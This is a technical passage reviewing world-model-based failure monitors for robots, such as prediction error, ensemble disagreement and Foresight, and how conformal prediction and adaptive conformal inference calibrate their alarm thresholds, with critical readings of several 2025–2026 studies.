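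*Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2025) uses the gap between imagined and observed states to detect sudden changes in how an environment looks or behaves. It compares a latent-state detector with one based on an ensemble and another based on raw observations, and finds that world models detected new kinds of transition more effectively than earlier methods.

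The distance between predicted and observed latent states does not reflect anything the encoder drops. If the encoder cannot represent a thin cable, neither state contains it, and the two can match perfectly while the robot drives into the cable. Similarly, an encoder that replaces an unfamiliar maze with a familiar one, as in Hansen and Wang's example, may do so in every frame, which leaves little difference for the monitor to measure.

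A large distance is also ambiguous, and developers have responded to it in opposite ways. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2026) treats a surprising input as a probable sensor fault and rejects it. In two driving simulators, this preserved the performance of agents whose sensors had become noisy. But the image of a child running into the road is also surprising, and rejecting it would discard the evidence of danger. Stopping the vehicle is safer in that case, but the vehicle would then also stop for every sensor glitch.

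### Domberg and Schildbach's emergency-stop monitor

Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, keep a DreamerV3 world model running alongside the controller that trained in it. At each step, the model predicts the next 16 observations. Once those steps have passed, the monitor computes the average error

eₜ = (1/16) Σ |x̂ₜ₊ᵢ − xₜ₊ᵢ|, for i from 1 to 16.

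One proposal is to trigger an emergency stop when the world model's prediction error exceeds a threshold. This method requires no knowledge of the task, but it assumes that the controller is unreliable wherever the model is. The argument for this assumption is that both are trained on the same data.

The monitor was tested in robot simulations that were changed mid-task. When gravity was raised by 50 per cent, a two-legged walker fell repeatedly, and each fall coincided with a rise in prediction error. In another test, the gear ratio of a robot arm's elbow was tripled while the arm held a ball in place. The smoothed error rose from about 0.4 to about 1.0, but it had peaked at about 1.5 earlier in the same run, when the healthy arm was fetching the ball. A fixed threshold low enough to catch the fault would have raised a false alarm during the pickup, so this monitor would need a threshold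 that depends on the stage of the task. The model also predicts reward, and the error in that prediction rose sharply after the fault, so it might better distinguish the fault from the normal pickup.

Domberg and Schildbach also hit a real 600-gram quadcopter with a broomstick as it flew around a small square. The error peaked clearly and returned to its previous level once the drone had rebalanced. The background error was higher and more variable than in simulation, partly because the real drone climbed more slowly than the simulated one. The reward error fell slightly at the moment of impact, so it is not a reliable substitute.

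These demonstrations use single runs and report no detection or false-alarm rates. Domberg and Schildbach could not distinguish the average error from noise for some of the changes they tried, although individual variables often changed noticeably. A local fault, such as the one in the elbow, strongly affects a few variables, and averaging over all variables dilutes the effect. They suggest monitoring variables separately or weighting them by their importance to safety. For a car, sideways error would count more than error along the lane, which the driver or controller can correct more easily.

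### Ensemble disagreement

A monitor that cannot wait for a measurement can ask several models the same question. Developers train M networks on the same data from different random starting weights. Given a state and a proposed action, network i predicts ŷᵢ, and the disagreement is the spread around the average prediction ȳ:

u = (1/M) Σ ‖ŷᵢ − ȳ‖².

The networks in an ensemble all fit the training data, so they agree where data are plentiful and diverge where data are missing, because each extrapolates differently. Their disagreement therefore measures epistemic uncertainty, and it can be computed for every action a planner is considering. Planners use it to avoid poorly understood actions, safety filters use it to reject them, and exploring robots use it to seek them out and collect data.

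Disagreement between networks measures only how much their predictions differ, so it can miss a mistake they share. If five networks learn braking distances from dry roads and none of their inputs reveals ice, all five will predict the same short stopping distance on an icy road, because the input looks exactly like their training data.

### Hansen and Wang's three signals

An ensemble multiplies the compute needed to train and run a model. Hansen and Wang instead compute three signals from a single world model, without extra training or labelled failures. Their model generates the next latent state by starting with random noise and removing it over several substeps, and two of the signals depend on that process.

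- **Round-trip residual**, ‖ẑ − Encode(Decode(ẑ))‖. The monitor decodes the predicted latent state into an image, encodes that image again and measures the change. A prediction unlike anything the encoder and decoder have learned to represent tends not to survive the round trip.
- **Flow instability.** At each substep, the network estimates the final, noise-free latent state. The signal is how much this estimate moves between substeps in the second half of the process. If the current state and action determine the outcome clearly, the estimate settles early.
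- **Variance across seeds.** The monitor repeats the prediction with different random noise, keeping the history and action the same, and measures the spread of the results. It resembles ensemble disagreement, but all the predictions come from one set of weights.

All three signals rise when a lot is happening in the scene, even if the predictions are good. Hansen and Wang therefore divide each by m, the typical change in the latent state per step.

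They tested the signals on about 9,000 held-out 24-frame sequences from the 200 simulated tasks on which the model had trained. For each sequence, they compared the image quality of the model's rollout with that of a forecast that repeats the last frame. Each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.80 in magnitude with this relative quality, with higher signals accompanying worse rollouts.

In a second test, they measured how well each signal identified two kinds of failure. For rollouts no better than the frozen frame, the AUCs were 0.919 for the round-trip residual, 0.939 for flow instability and 0.934 for variance across seeds. For predictions that ignore the action, the AUCs ranged from 0.868 to 0.887. But m alone scored 0.927 on the first kind of failure, probably because a frozen frame is hard to beat in scenes where little moves. Predictions for such scenes often count as failures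 even when the error is small. Dividing by m builds this effect into the signals. Without the division, flow instability scored 0.854.

The signals add more on ignored actions, where m alone scored 0.803. Hansen and Wang aggregated this second test by task, so it is better evidence about which tasks the model handles badly than about the dangerous moments within a task that a run-time monitor has to detect.

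### Errors that look familiar

Many internal signals are based on the assumption that a wrong prediction will look unusual inside the model. *MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) makes this assumption explicit. It trains a separate network on real transitions to estimate how far, and in which direction, a predicted latent state would have to move to become a plausible successor of the current one. If the distance is large, the prediction counts as a hallucination. In two simulated navigation tasks, the network distinguished accurate from inaccurate predictions with AUCs of 0.80 and 0.69, compared with 0.65 and 0.63 for a simple Gaussian model of normal states. The network also showed which parts of the image were wrong.

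A world model can predict a state that is reachable from the current one but is not the state the chosen action leads to. Alrasheed and colleagues built a second detector for such errors, which infers the action from the predicted transition and compares it with the real action. It scored 0.49, no better than chance, because the world model had used the action to make its prediction and even its hallucinations were usually consistent with that action. They acknowledge that their main detector may fail when errors stay close to normal states.

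Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, found errors of this sort in the recurrent world models used by the Dreamer family. They trained models from camera images on four simulated tasks (balancing a pole and moving three kinds of robot), five times per task. For each model, they also trained five networks to predict the next latent state and measured how much those networks disagreed. They then ran 50-step rollouts from starting states with very low or very high disagreement. A decoder converted the latent states into body positions, and the simulator executed the same actions to show where the body would really have gone.

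Disagreement stayed low throughout rollouts from familiar starting states, while the position error kept growing. In rollouts from unfamiliar states, disagreement began high but soon fell to the same low level, and the error again grew. The models also consistently predicted higher rewards than the simulator gave. When the model received a new image at every step, its predictions stayed accurate from familiar states and improved from unfamiliar ones.

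Berger and colleagues explain this as an attraction towards familiar regions of the latent space. For example, when a walking robot starts to trip, a model trained on thousands of normal strides and few falls may drift back into predicting a normal stride within a few steps. Each later prediction then starts from a state that is common in the training data, so the five networks agree on what follows. Their agreement would be justified if the robot were still in mid-stride, but the real robot has fallen.

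The attraction is less well supported than the growing error. The evidence for it comes from two-dimensional plots of the best training run for each task, and Berger and colleagues call it an observation rather than a definitive finding. Part of the fall in disagreement may also come from how they selected the unfamiliar starting states. They chose states with some of the highest disagreement measured, and extreme values tend to be followed by less extreme ones. This selection cannot explain why, from familiar starting states, the error grew while disagreement stayed low and flat.

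### How far the two results conflict

Hansen and Wang found that internal signals track rollout error, but Berger and colleagues found that disagreement does not. Their experiments differ in almost every way.

| | Hansen and Wang | Berger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Transformer with 350 million parameters and 4,096 latent values | Small recurrent model with about 230 latent values, plus a variant with discrete values |
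| Test data | About 9,000 sequences from 200 tasks | Selected starting states from four tasks |
| Length | 24 frames | 50 steps |
| Signal | Three signals from the model itself | Disagreement among five added networks |
| Error | Image quality relative to a frozen frame | Distance between predicted and simulated body positions |
| Comparison | Between sequences | From step to step within rollouts |
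| Result | Rank correlation of about 0.80 in size | Disagreement stays low or falls while error grows |

The difference in comparison matters most because a signal can rank whole sequences well, by being high when the model starts from an unfamiliar state, and still fail to follow the error as the rollout gets longer. Berger and colleagues' results fit this reading, since their ensemble flagged unfamiliar states at the start. Disagreement measures whether the next step is hard to predict from the current latent state, so it can miss that this state no longer matches the machine.

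The architectures may also behave differently. Berger and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from how recurrent Dreamer models learn their latent states, and that better uncertainty estimates alone would not fix it. They contrast these models with an ensemble that predicts physical variables directly. On a similar running task, the ensemble's predictions became unstable from an unfamiliar starting state, and its disagreement rose with the error. Nobody has yet run Hansen and Wang's signals on Berger's rollouts. The round-trip residual would probably miss the error too, because a rollout that has drifted into a normal stride decodes into a normal image, which should re-encode to nearly the same latent state.

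Until someone tests this, a designer can rely on internal signals most in the first few steps after a real observation. Low uncertainty at step 40 of a rollout is weak evidence that the prediction is right. Averaging the signal over the whole rollout can also hide a high value at the start, because the later values are low. Taking the maximum would preserve it.

### A monitor for a two-armed robot

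*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho et al., 2026) compares prediction error and internal uncertainty on the same real robot. A remote operator used the two-armed robot to plug cables into data-centre equipment, and the main failure was a dropped cable. The monitor compresses the views from the gripper cameras with Cosmos Tokenizer, a pretrained image encoder from NVIDIA. A world model with about 570,000 trainable parameters then predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each value in the next latent state. Ward and colleagues trained this model only on normal runs, so a large average standard deviation should indicate an unfamiliar situation.

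The study used 83 normal runs for training and validation and held out 14 more. It split those 14 in half at random 32 times. In each split, seven runs were used to set the alarm threshold by conformal prediction, with a target of at most 15 per cent false alarms, and the other seven were used to test it. The test also included nine failed runs.

The uncertainty signal detected 95.1 per cent of the failures on average and raised a false alarm on 12.1 per cent of normal runs. The prediction error in latent space detected 87.5 per cent, with false alarms on 11.7 per cent. Ward and colleagues conclude that uncertainty is the more reliable signal, and suggest that an unfamiliar situation can produce a small prediction error by chance. But there were only nine failed runs, so the difference in detection is less than one run. The false-alarm rate for uncertainty also had a standard deviation of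 17 percentage points across splits. The results show that both signals can work on a real robot, but not which is better.

The rates are per run, and each run lasted between 18 seconds and three minutes. If runs lasted two minutes, a 12 per cent rate would mean three or four false alarms an hour, compared with 360 from an innovation test with a 1 per cent rate per step. All the methods computed a score more than nine times a second, but on an H100, a powerful data-centre processor that few robots carry. The monitor also smooths its score over 50 samples, which would span more than five seconds at nine samples a second, although recent samples count most.

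In one failed run, the uncertainty rose sharply before the robot dropped the cable. It also rose whenever the robot tried to grasp a cable, because grasps made up a small part of the training data. Ward and colleagues do not report how much warning the monitor gives on average.

### Foresight

A monitor can also learn to recognise failures. *Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the world model V-JEPA 2-AC to predict the latent state after the robot's next block of actions. A small transformer takes the sequence of predicted states so far and outputs a failure score between 0 and 1. The transformer is trained on past runs labelled only as successes or failures. The alarm threshold varies over time and is set by conformal prediction on successful runs.

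Zhang and colleagues tested Foresight on robots that follow written instructions, in three sets of simulated tasks. They measured how well each run's highest score separated failures from successes.

| Simulated tasks | Average length of a successful run | AUC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long | 253 steps | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| ManiSkill-Long | 1,484 steps | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| BEHAVIOR-1K | 8,557 steps | 0.76 | 0.78 |

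Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raise no alarm. A value of 0.78 means that the miss rate and false-alarm rate average 22 per cent, but one could be much higher than the other. Zhang and colleagues picked the target false-alarm rate that gave the best balanced accuracy for each set of tasks (2 per cent for the first two and 20 per cent for BEHAVIOR-1K), which probably inflates the results.

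A detector could also score well on LIBERO-Long by recognising a difficult task, without detecting anything going wrong during the run. The robot always succeeded at one of the ten tasks and failed 49 times out of 50 at another, and the random split put runs of the same tasks in both the training and test data. Ranking each run only by its task's overall failure rate would give an AUC of about 0.86, close to Foresight's 0.89. BEHAVIOR-1K is a better test because half the runs of every task failed, so recognising the task doesn't help. Foresight's AUC of 0.76 there is modest, but the best competing method scored 0.72.

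On real robot arms, the AUC ranged from 0.79 to 0.93 across four controllers. Foresight did not always transfer from one controller to another. When trained on a controller that often recovered from mistakes, it scored 0.94 on a simpler one. When trained on the simpler controller and tested on the other, it scored 0.56, possibly because its training data contained no recoveries and it classified the first mistake as a failure.

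Zhang and colleagues list the computation required and the delay as limitations but don't report a measured delay. Foresight computes a score only when the controller plans a new block of actions, and on one real arm a block lasted 100 steps. If a cable or toy slipped just after a score, the slip would go unnoticed until the next block, however fast the computer was.

### Early and late warnings

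Prediction error can be measured only for the action that the machine takes. A drone that compares 512 possible action sequences, as in the work of Rao and colleagues, gets a measurement for just one of them. Internal uncertainty can be computed for all 512, so the planner can avoid a doubtful sequence before the drone moves. Of the two signals, only uncertainty can prevent a first bad action, provided that it is high where the model is unreliable.

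The further ahead a monitor compares predictions with measurements, the longer it must wait to measure the error. Suppose a controller runs at 20 Hz, the model is wrong by 1 mm per step in a constant direction, and sensor noise is about 2 mm. A one-step comparison takes 0.05 seconds, but noise hides the error. After 16 steps, the error has grown to about 16 mm and is clearly larger than the noise, but an arm moving at half a metre per second has travelled 40 cm in the 0.8 seconds that have passed. A monitor can therefore use short comparisons to detect large, sudden faults but needs longer ones to detect slow drifts.

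Monitoring both signals makes an alarm easier to interpret. High uncertainty followed by a small error suggests an unusual situation that the model still predicted well. Low uncertainty followed by a large error is more serious, since either the model is overconfident or something in the machine has changed. However, letting either signal trigger a stop increases false alarms. If each signal has a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the combined rate can reach 2 per cent.

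Some mistakes produce neither a large prediction error nor high internal uncertainty. Duan and colleagues recorded a missed grasp in which the predicted images showed fruit in a gripper that had closed on nothing. A model that has learned from many successful grasps may be confident about that prediction. If the monitor measures only the arm's joints, which move exactly as predicted, the measured error is also small. A force sensor in the fingers or a camera on the gripper would reveal the mistake almost immediately.

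## Turning a warning signal into calibrated confidence

A warning signal such as prediction error or ensemble disagreement has no natural threshold. A latent prediction error of 1.4 may be ordinary for one robot and a sign of serious trouble for another. Calibration relates the signal's value to a frequency that someone can check.

In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) define a monitor as well calibrated if events it forecasts with probability p happen about a fraction p of the time. If a monitor gives a car a 90 per cent chance of staying on the track on each of 200 occasions, the car should leave the track on about 20 of them. To measure miscalibration, they sort the forecasts into bins and compare the average forecast in each bin with the share of cases that turned out safe. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number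 of cases in each bin.

A useless monitor can have an expected calibration error of zero. If 10 per cent of runs fail, a monitor that always forecasts a 10 per cent chance of failure is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts do not distinguish runs that will fail from runs that won't. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (0 or 1), reflects this shortcoming. It is 0.09 for that monitor and 0 for one that correctly predicts every outcome with certainty.

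Many monitors only raise alarms, so calibrating them means choosing a threshold that gives a stated rate of false alarms or misses. Conformal prediction sets this threshold for any signal, without assuming that the errors are Gaussian or that the model is accurate.

### The conformal recipe

Suppose an engineer wants to set the tolerance for a water tank's mass-balance residual so that at most 2 per cent of normal filling runs raise an alarm.

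1. Fix the model and the score. Here the score is the largest residual in a run.
2. Record n normal runs that played no part in training, and compute the score of each.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold. Here α is the permitted false-alarm rate, and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Raise an alarm whenever the score of a new run exceeds the threshold.

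With 99 runs and α = 0.02, k is 98, so the threshold is the second-highest score. If the new run is of the same kind as the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. Only two of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 2 per cent. This guarantee holds even if the model is poor, although the threshold will then be high.

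The "+ 1" in the formula counts the new run, and leaving it out matters when there are few runs. Without it, the chance that a new score stays within the threshold is ⌈n(1 − α)⌉/(n + 1), according to Gibbs and Candès (2021) in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. With seven runs and a target of 15 per cent, the uncorrected rule sets the threshold at the sixth score and gives false alarms 25 per cent of the time. The corrected rule uses the seventh score and gives false alarms 12.5 per cent of the time. Ward and colleagues calibrated their two-armed robot's monitor on seven runs with this target and measured a false-alarm rate of about 12 per cent. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which monitors robots by tracking the objects they handle, uses the uncorrected rule and treats its error rate as approximate.

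To limit misses instead, the engineer calibrates on n recorded hazards. For a permitted miss rate δ, the threshold is the k-th lowest of their scores, where k = ⌊δ(n + 1)⌋, and the monitor raises an alarm at or above it. At most a fraction δ of new hazards should score below the threshold.

A single threshold can guarantee a bound on either the false-alarm rate or the miss rate, but not both. Ward and colleagues calibrated on normal runs alone, so their method bounds the false-alarm rate, while its miss rate depends on the quality of the signal. A filter calibrated on hazards bounds the miss rate but may block any number of safe actions.

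### The price of a low error rate

The rank k must be at least 1, which requires δ(n + 1) ≥ 1, or

n ≥ 1/δ − 1.

The same minimum applies to false alarms.

| Permitted error rate | Calibration cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 9 |
| 2 per cent | 49 |
| 0.1 per cent | 999 |
| One in a million | 999,999 |

Normal runs are usually easy to collect, but failures are expensive and sometimes dangerous. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), which is about predicting failures in robots that follow written instructions, uses calibration sets of 158 to 209 labelled episodes, including 92 to 120 failures. An engineer who used this recipe to calibrate a miss rate on 92 failures could guarantee a rate no lower than 1 in 93, or about 1.1 per cent. Guaranteeing a rate of one in a million would require a million recorded failures,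 which no robotics laboratory could collect.

At the minimum sample size, the threshold also depends on a single case. With 49 hazards and a 2 per cent target, the threshold is the lowest of the 49 scores, so one unusual hazard with a very low score would make the monitor raise alarms almost all the time.

The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets that an engineer might have drawn. With 49 hazards, the true miss rate is above 5 per cent if none of the 49 falls in the lowest-scoring 5 per cent of hazards, which has a probability of 0.95⁴⁹, or about 8 per cent. So about one team in twelve that followed the procedure correctly would have a monitor that misses more than 5 per cent of hazards, and the team could not tell this from its calibration data. With larger calibration sets, the true miss rate varies considerably less from one set to another.

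### One score for each run

The recipe assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration cases and the new case could be reordered without changing their joint probability. Independent cases drawn under the same conditions are exchangeable, but successive steps of one run are not. A robot's position at one step largely determines its position at the next, and a fault that starts halfway through a run affects every later step. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) give this as their reason for not applying the ordinary recipe to the states and actions within a run in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*.

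Treating steps from the same run as independent makes a dataset look larger than it is. An engineer with 100 runs of 1,000 steps each has only 100 independent cases, because steps in the same run share conditions. If one run used a worn pump, for example, the wear affects all 1,000 of its steps. The data therefore support an error rate of 1 in 101 at best, not the 1 in 100,001 that counting every step separately would suggest.

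The usual solution is to give each run one score and calibrate on those scores. *Efficient Quantification of Time-Series Prediction Error* (2025) assumes exchangeability only between whole trajectories and allows any correlation between the steps inside them. The simplest score is the highest value of the signal during the run. If that value is below the threshold, every step is below it, so a 2 per cent false-alarm rate applies to the whole run. *Conformalized Adaptive Forecasting of Heterogeneous Trajectories* (2024) proves the equivalent result for prediction bands, showing that the band contains the entire true path with the chosen probability.

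A single maximum suits machines whose signal stays in a similar range throughout a task. It works badly for the robot arm that Domberg and Schildbach tested, because the arm's prediction error was higher when it was healthy and fetching a ball than after its elbow failed. One remedy is to measure how far the signal departs from its normal value at each moment of the task. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses 30 per cent of its calibration runs to compute the average signal at each step. It uses the other 70 per cent to find the largest departures from that average, and sets a threshold that varies over time.

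The calibration data must be split because the runs used to compute the average fit it better than a new run would. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (2023) splits its data for the same reason, using one part to choose a weight for each time step and the other to set the threshold.

A rate per run also depends on run length. If operators switch from two-minute to ten-minute runs and keep the old threshold, the signal has more chances to exceed it in each run, and the original guarantee no longer applies.

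Whole runs stop being exchangeable when conditions change. Ward and colleagues list changes in the environment, operators' habits, hardware wear and sensor drift as reasons a threshold may give the wrong error rate in service. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* calibrates on successful runs of familiar tasks and describes its false-alarm guarantee as only approximate when it monitors unfamiliar ones. The monitor in *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) has the same weakness. It separated successes, failures and unfamiliar cases in industrial gauge inspection with more than 90 per cent accuracy, but its thresholds are fixed, and the paper leaves the problem of shifts between calibration and test data to future work.

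### Adjusting the threshold during operation

Gibbs and Candès drop the assumption of exchangeability and correct the threshold as errors occur. Their method, adaptive conformal inference, keeps a working error rate αₜ and updates it after every step:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ).

Here α is the target error rate and λ is the step size. The error errₜ is 1 if the latest score exceeded the threshold and 0 otherwise. The next threshold is the value that a fraction 1 − αₜ₊₁ of past scores fall below. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, each error lowers the working rate αₜ by 0.04, which raises the threshold, and each step without an error raises the working rate by 0.01. The changes cancel when one step in five is an error.

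The working rate can't drift far. If it falls below 0, the method sets an infinite threshold, so no error can occur and the rate rises again. If it goes above 1, every step counts as an error and the rate falls. It therefore stays between −λ and 1 + λ. Adding up the updates over T steps gives

αₜ₊₁ − α₁ = λ Σ(α − errₜ), with t = T on the left.

The left side is limited, so the surplus or shortage of errors must be limited too. If the working rate starts at α, dividing by Tλ gives

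|average error rate − α| ≤ (max{α, 1 − α} + λ)/(Tλ).

For α = 0.2, λ = 0.05 and T = 500, the bound is 0.85/25 = 0.034, or 3.4 percentage points. The error rate over those 500 steps must be between 16.6 and 23.4 per cent, whatever happens to the machine. Over 50 steps the bound is 34 percentage points, which allows any rate from zero to 54 per cent.

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, use these values of α and λ in a safety filter for a robot arm that runs at 15 steps a second. At that speed, 500 steps take about 33 seconds, and the target allows 100 errors, or nearly seven seconds' worth. The bound does not limit when these errors occur. Starting from a working rate of 0.2, a sudden change can cause five errors in a row before the threshold becomes infinite, and more if a calm period had raised the working rate. For a drone approaching a wall, those may be the only steps that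 matter, and errors are likely to cluster there because the model is most likely to be wrong during a sudden change.

A method can meet a target error rate of exactly 20 per cent without providing any information, by using an infinite threshold on four steps out of every five and an impossibly low one on the fifth.

In practice the method keeps the error rate much closer to the target than its bound guarantees. Gibbs and Candès tested it on daily stock-market volatility with a target error rate of 10 per cent and a step size of 0.005. With these settings, the bound allows the error rate over 500 days to miss the target by 36 percentage points, but the rate in 500-day windows stayed within the range expected from chance. A version with a fixed working rate failed badly on some stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. A larger step size reacts faster but makes the threshold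 swing more. The follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), makes the method adapt to changes in the size of the shift and adds bounds for shorter periods, which require the scores to be distributed smoothly enough.

Adapting the threshold helps a monitor when the threshold sets the width of an error bar around each prediction, because repeated errors widen the bar and make the controller more cautious. If the threshold instead triggers an alarm, repeated errors raise it until only one step in five exceeds it, so a stuck valve gradually sets off fewer alarms. In that case engineers should also keep a fixed threshold, or treat a steep rise in the adaptive one as a warning.

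Huriot and colleagues use the method to make a safety filter more cautious. The filter hands control to a learned safe policy when recent errors make its safety estimates doubtful. The researchers call the result a "soft" guarantee. The filter becomes more careful in response to early violations, so it has to make some mistakes before it adapts.

### Calibrating on a physical equation

Ordinary conformal prediction requires the right answer for every calibration case. For networks that imitate slow physics simulations, each right answer means another run of the simulation. *Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Models using Conformal Prediction* (Gopakumar, Gray and colleagues, 2024) calibrates such networks with this method, counting each complete simulation or forecast as one case. Every cell of the predicted grid gets an error bar, but each guarantee covers only one cell. Some of the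 outputs have more than 20 million values, so at 95 per cent coverage about a million would fall outside their error bars on average.

Gopakumar, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Physics-Informed Uncertainty Quantification*, avoid the slow simulation by scoring a prediction against an equation. For a wave of height u travelling at speed c, the equation is

∂²u/∂t² = c²(∂²u/∂x² + ∂²u/∂y²).

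The residual is the equation's left side minus its right side, estimated from differences between neighbouring cells and time steps. An exact solution has a residual of zero, so calibration does not require solving the equation. The network makes predictions from many starting conditions, and the sizes of their residuals are the calibration scores. The score at the usual rank is the limit that a new prediction's residual should stay within at the chosen rate. The starting conditions must be exchangeable with those that occur later.

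The method can set limits for single cells or for a whole prediction. The cell-by-cell version shows where in a prediction the physics looks wrong. The whole-prediction version divides the residual in each cell by its typical spread and uses the largest value to accept or reject the entire prediction. Rejected cases go to the slow solver. The limits for a whole prediction are much wider than those for single cells, by a factor of 50 in a test on a simple fluid equation.

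Gopakumar and colleagues compared the method with several others, including ensembles of networks, at a target of about 95 per cent. They tested on starting conditions from the same range as the training data and from a different range.

| Equation | Residuals within the limit, familiar / unfamiliar | True values within the ensemble's error bars, familiar / unfamiliar | Increase in the network's prediction error on unfamiliar conditions |
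|---|---|---|---|
| Waves | 95.5% / 95.4% | 98.0% / 83.4% | About 140 times |
| Fluid flow (Navier–Stokes) | 95.4% / 95.6% | 91.3% / 30.7% | About 35 times |
| Magnetised plasma | 95.5% / 95.7% | 78.2% / 39.6% | About 21 times |

The theorem guarantees the steady 95 per cent when validation and calibration use starting conditions from the same range, as they did here. The result therefore does not show that a threshold would still work after an unanticipated shift. The residual and ensemble columns also measure different things, since only the ensemble's error bars are meant to contain the true values. Coverage did not change even though the prediction error grew by a factor of 21 to 140.

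The width of the limit is more informative than its coverage. When Gopakumar and colleagues calibrated a well-trained and a badly trained network on the same equation, both reached their target coverage, but the bad network's limits were much wider. To judge whether a limit is wide, they suggest comparing it with the residual of one trusted numerical simulation, which will not be exactly zero because the grid is coarse.

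They also applied the method to two models of tokamaks, the ring-shaped machines that hold fusion plasma in a magnetic field. One model predicts how blobs of plasma move, about a million times faster than the usual solver, and the other predicts the magnetic field that holds the plasma in balance. In the plasma model, large residuals appeared in much the same places as large prediction errors.

### Why a small residual can hide a large error

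An equation usually has many solutions, and only the starting and boundary conditions determine which one is right. For example, still water satisfies the wave equation everywhere, so a network that ignored the initial wave and predicted still water would have a residual of zero and the tightest possible limit, even though its prediction was wrong. Gopakumar and colleagues leave the boundary conditions out of their main score but show that the same method can calibrate them separately.

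Even when a prediction starts from the correct state, the same residual can lead to very different errors. If the prediction error e grows according to de/dt = a·e + r, where r is a constant residual of 0.01 per second, the error after five seconds is r(exp(5a) − 1)/a. If the system damps disturbances, with a = −1 per second, the error is about 0.01. If it amplifies them, with a = 1 per second, the error is about 1.5, roughly 150 times as large. Converting a limit on the residual into a limit on the prediction error therefore requires knowing how the system amplifies errors. Gopakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their limits do not apply to the physical variables, and that the conversion may need approximations or computationally intensive sampling.

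Yu, Ho and Wang (2025) make the same objection about networks trained to satisfy an equation in *A Conformal Prediction Framework for Uncertainty Quantification in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*. They argue that residuals show local violations of the equation but give no statistically meaningful bound on the true error, and they calibrate against data instead. For a working machine, the equation itself may also be wrong, as when a tank leaks and its mass balance doesn't include the leak.

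### Hazards hidden in an average

Calibrating on real hazards avoids this problem, but the miss rate is then an average over every kind of hazard in the calibration set. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, show how far the miss rate for one kind of hazard can differ from such an average. In their simulation, a planner uses a world model to steer a ball through a U-shaped maze. A block placed at random in the maze is visible in the camera images but does not affect the ball's measured position and speed.

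A filter checks each action, a series of five pushes, and brakes if it rejects the action. An action counts as a hazard if the ball would touch a wall or the block during the pushes or the braking that follows. Mootz and colleagues recorded 3,000 episodes of random actions, 16.8 per cent of which were hazards. They set each filter's threshold for a miss rate of 2 per cent, using one hazard from each of 598 episodes. The threshold is the eleventh-lowest score among these hazards, because ⌊0.02 × (598 + 1)⌋ = 11.

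They compared three places where a filter can get its information:

- **The planner's latent state.** The world model learns without safety labels, and a classifier reads its 192 latent values.
- **A jointly trained latent state.** The world model also learns to predict whether an action is safe, so the planner's needs and the filter's needs shape the same encoder.
- **A separate safety encoder.** A second network turns the camera images and the ball's motion into 20 values and learns only from the safety labels. The planner's model stays unchanged.

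All three filters accepted about 2 per cent of hazards, as the guarantee requires. But the filter on the planner's latent state accepted 15.3 per cent of the hazards caused by the block. Its overall rate was still low because most hazards involved walls. If one hazard in ten came from the block, for example, accepting 15.3 per cent of those would add only 1.5 percentage points to the overall rate.

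The encoder had discarded information about the block. Mootz and colleagues showed this with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, which made the same action hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. The filter on the planner's latent state rejected the action in both scenes in 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes in the other 116. A better classifier could not have fixed this, because the two scenes in each pair had nearly identical latent values.

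A filter that confuses safe and dangerous situations can keep its miss rate low only by refusing safe actions. To measure how often a latent state forces this choice, Mootz and colleagues group similar latent values into 100 clusters and similar actions into nine bins. Each combination of a cluster and a bin is a cell. The overlap is

D₀ = (safe actions in cells that also contain a hazard) / (all safe actions).

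A filter that makes one decision per cell can refuse every recorded hazard only by refusing every cell that contains one, along with all the safe actions in those cells. The overlap is therefore the smallest share of safe actions that such a filter can refuse without accepting any recorded hazard.

| | Planner's latent state | Jointly trained latent state | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
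| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Block hazards accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Scene pairs told apart | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |

Adding safety labels to the world model's training changed little, but the separate encoder halved the number of safe actions refused. Its advantage was greater at lower miss rates. At a miss rate of 0.2 per cent, the first two filters in the table refused 67 and 64 per cent of safe actions, while the one with the separate encoder refused 28 per cent. At a miss rate of 20 per cent, all three refused about 4 per cent.

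The overlap is useful for comparing latent states but does not predict how a real filter will perform. The planner's latent state had an overlap of at least 96 per cent, yet its filter refused only 30 per cent of safe actions, because a trained classifier can make different decisions within a cell and because the target allows some misses. The overlap also depends on cell size. With 200 clusters instead of 100, it fell to between 84 and 86 per cent for the planner's latent state and to 37 per cent for the safety encoder.

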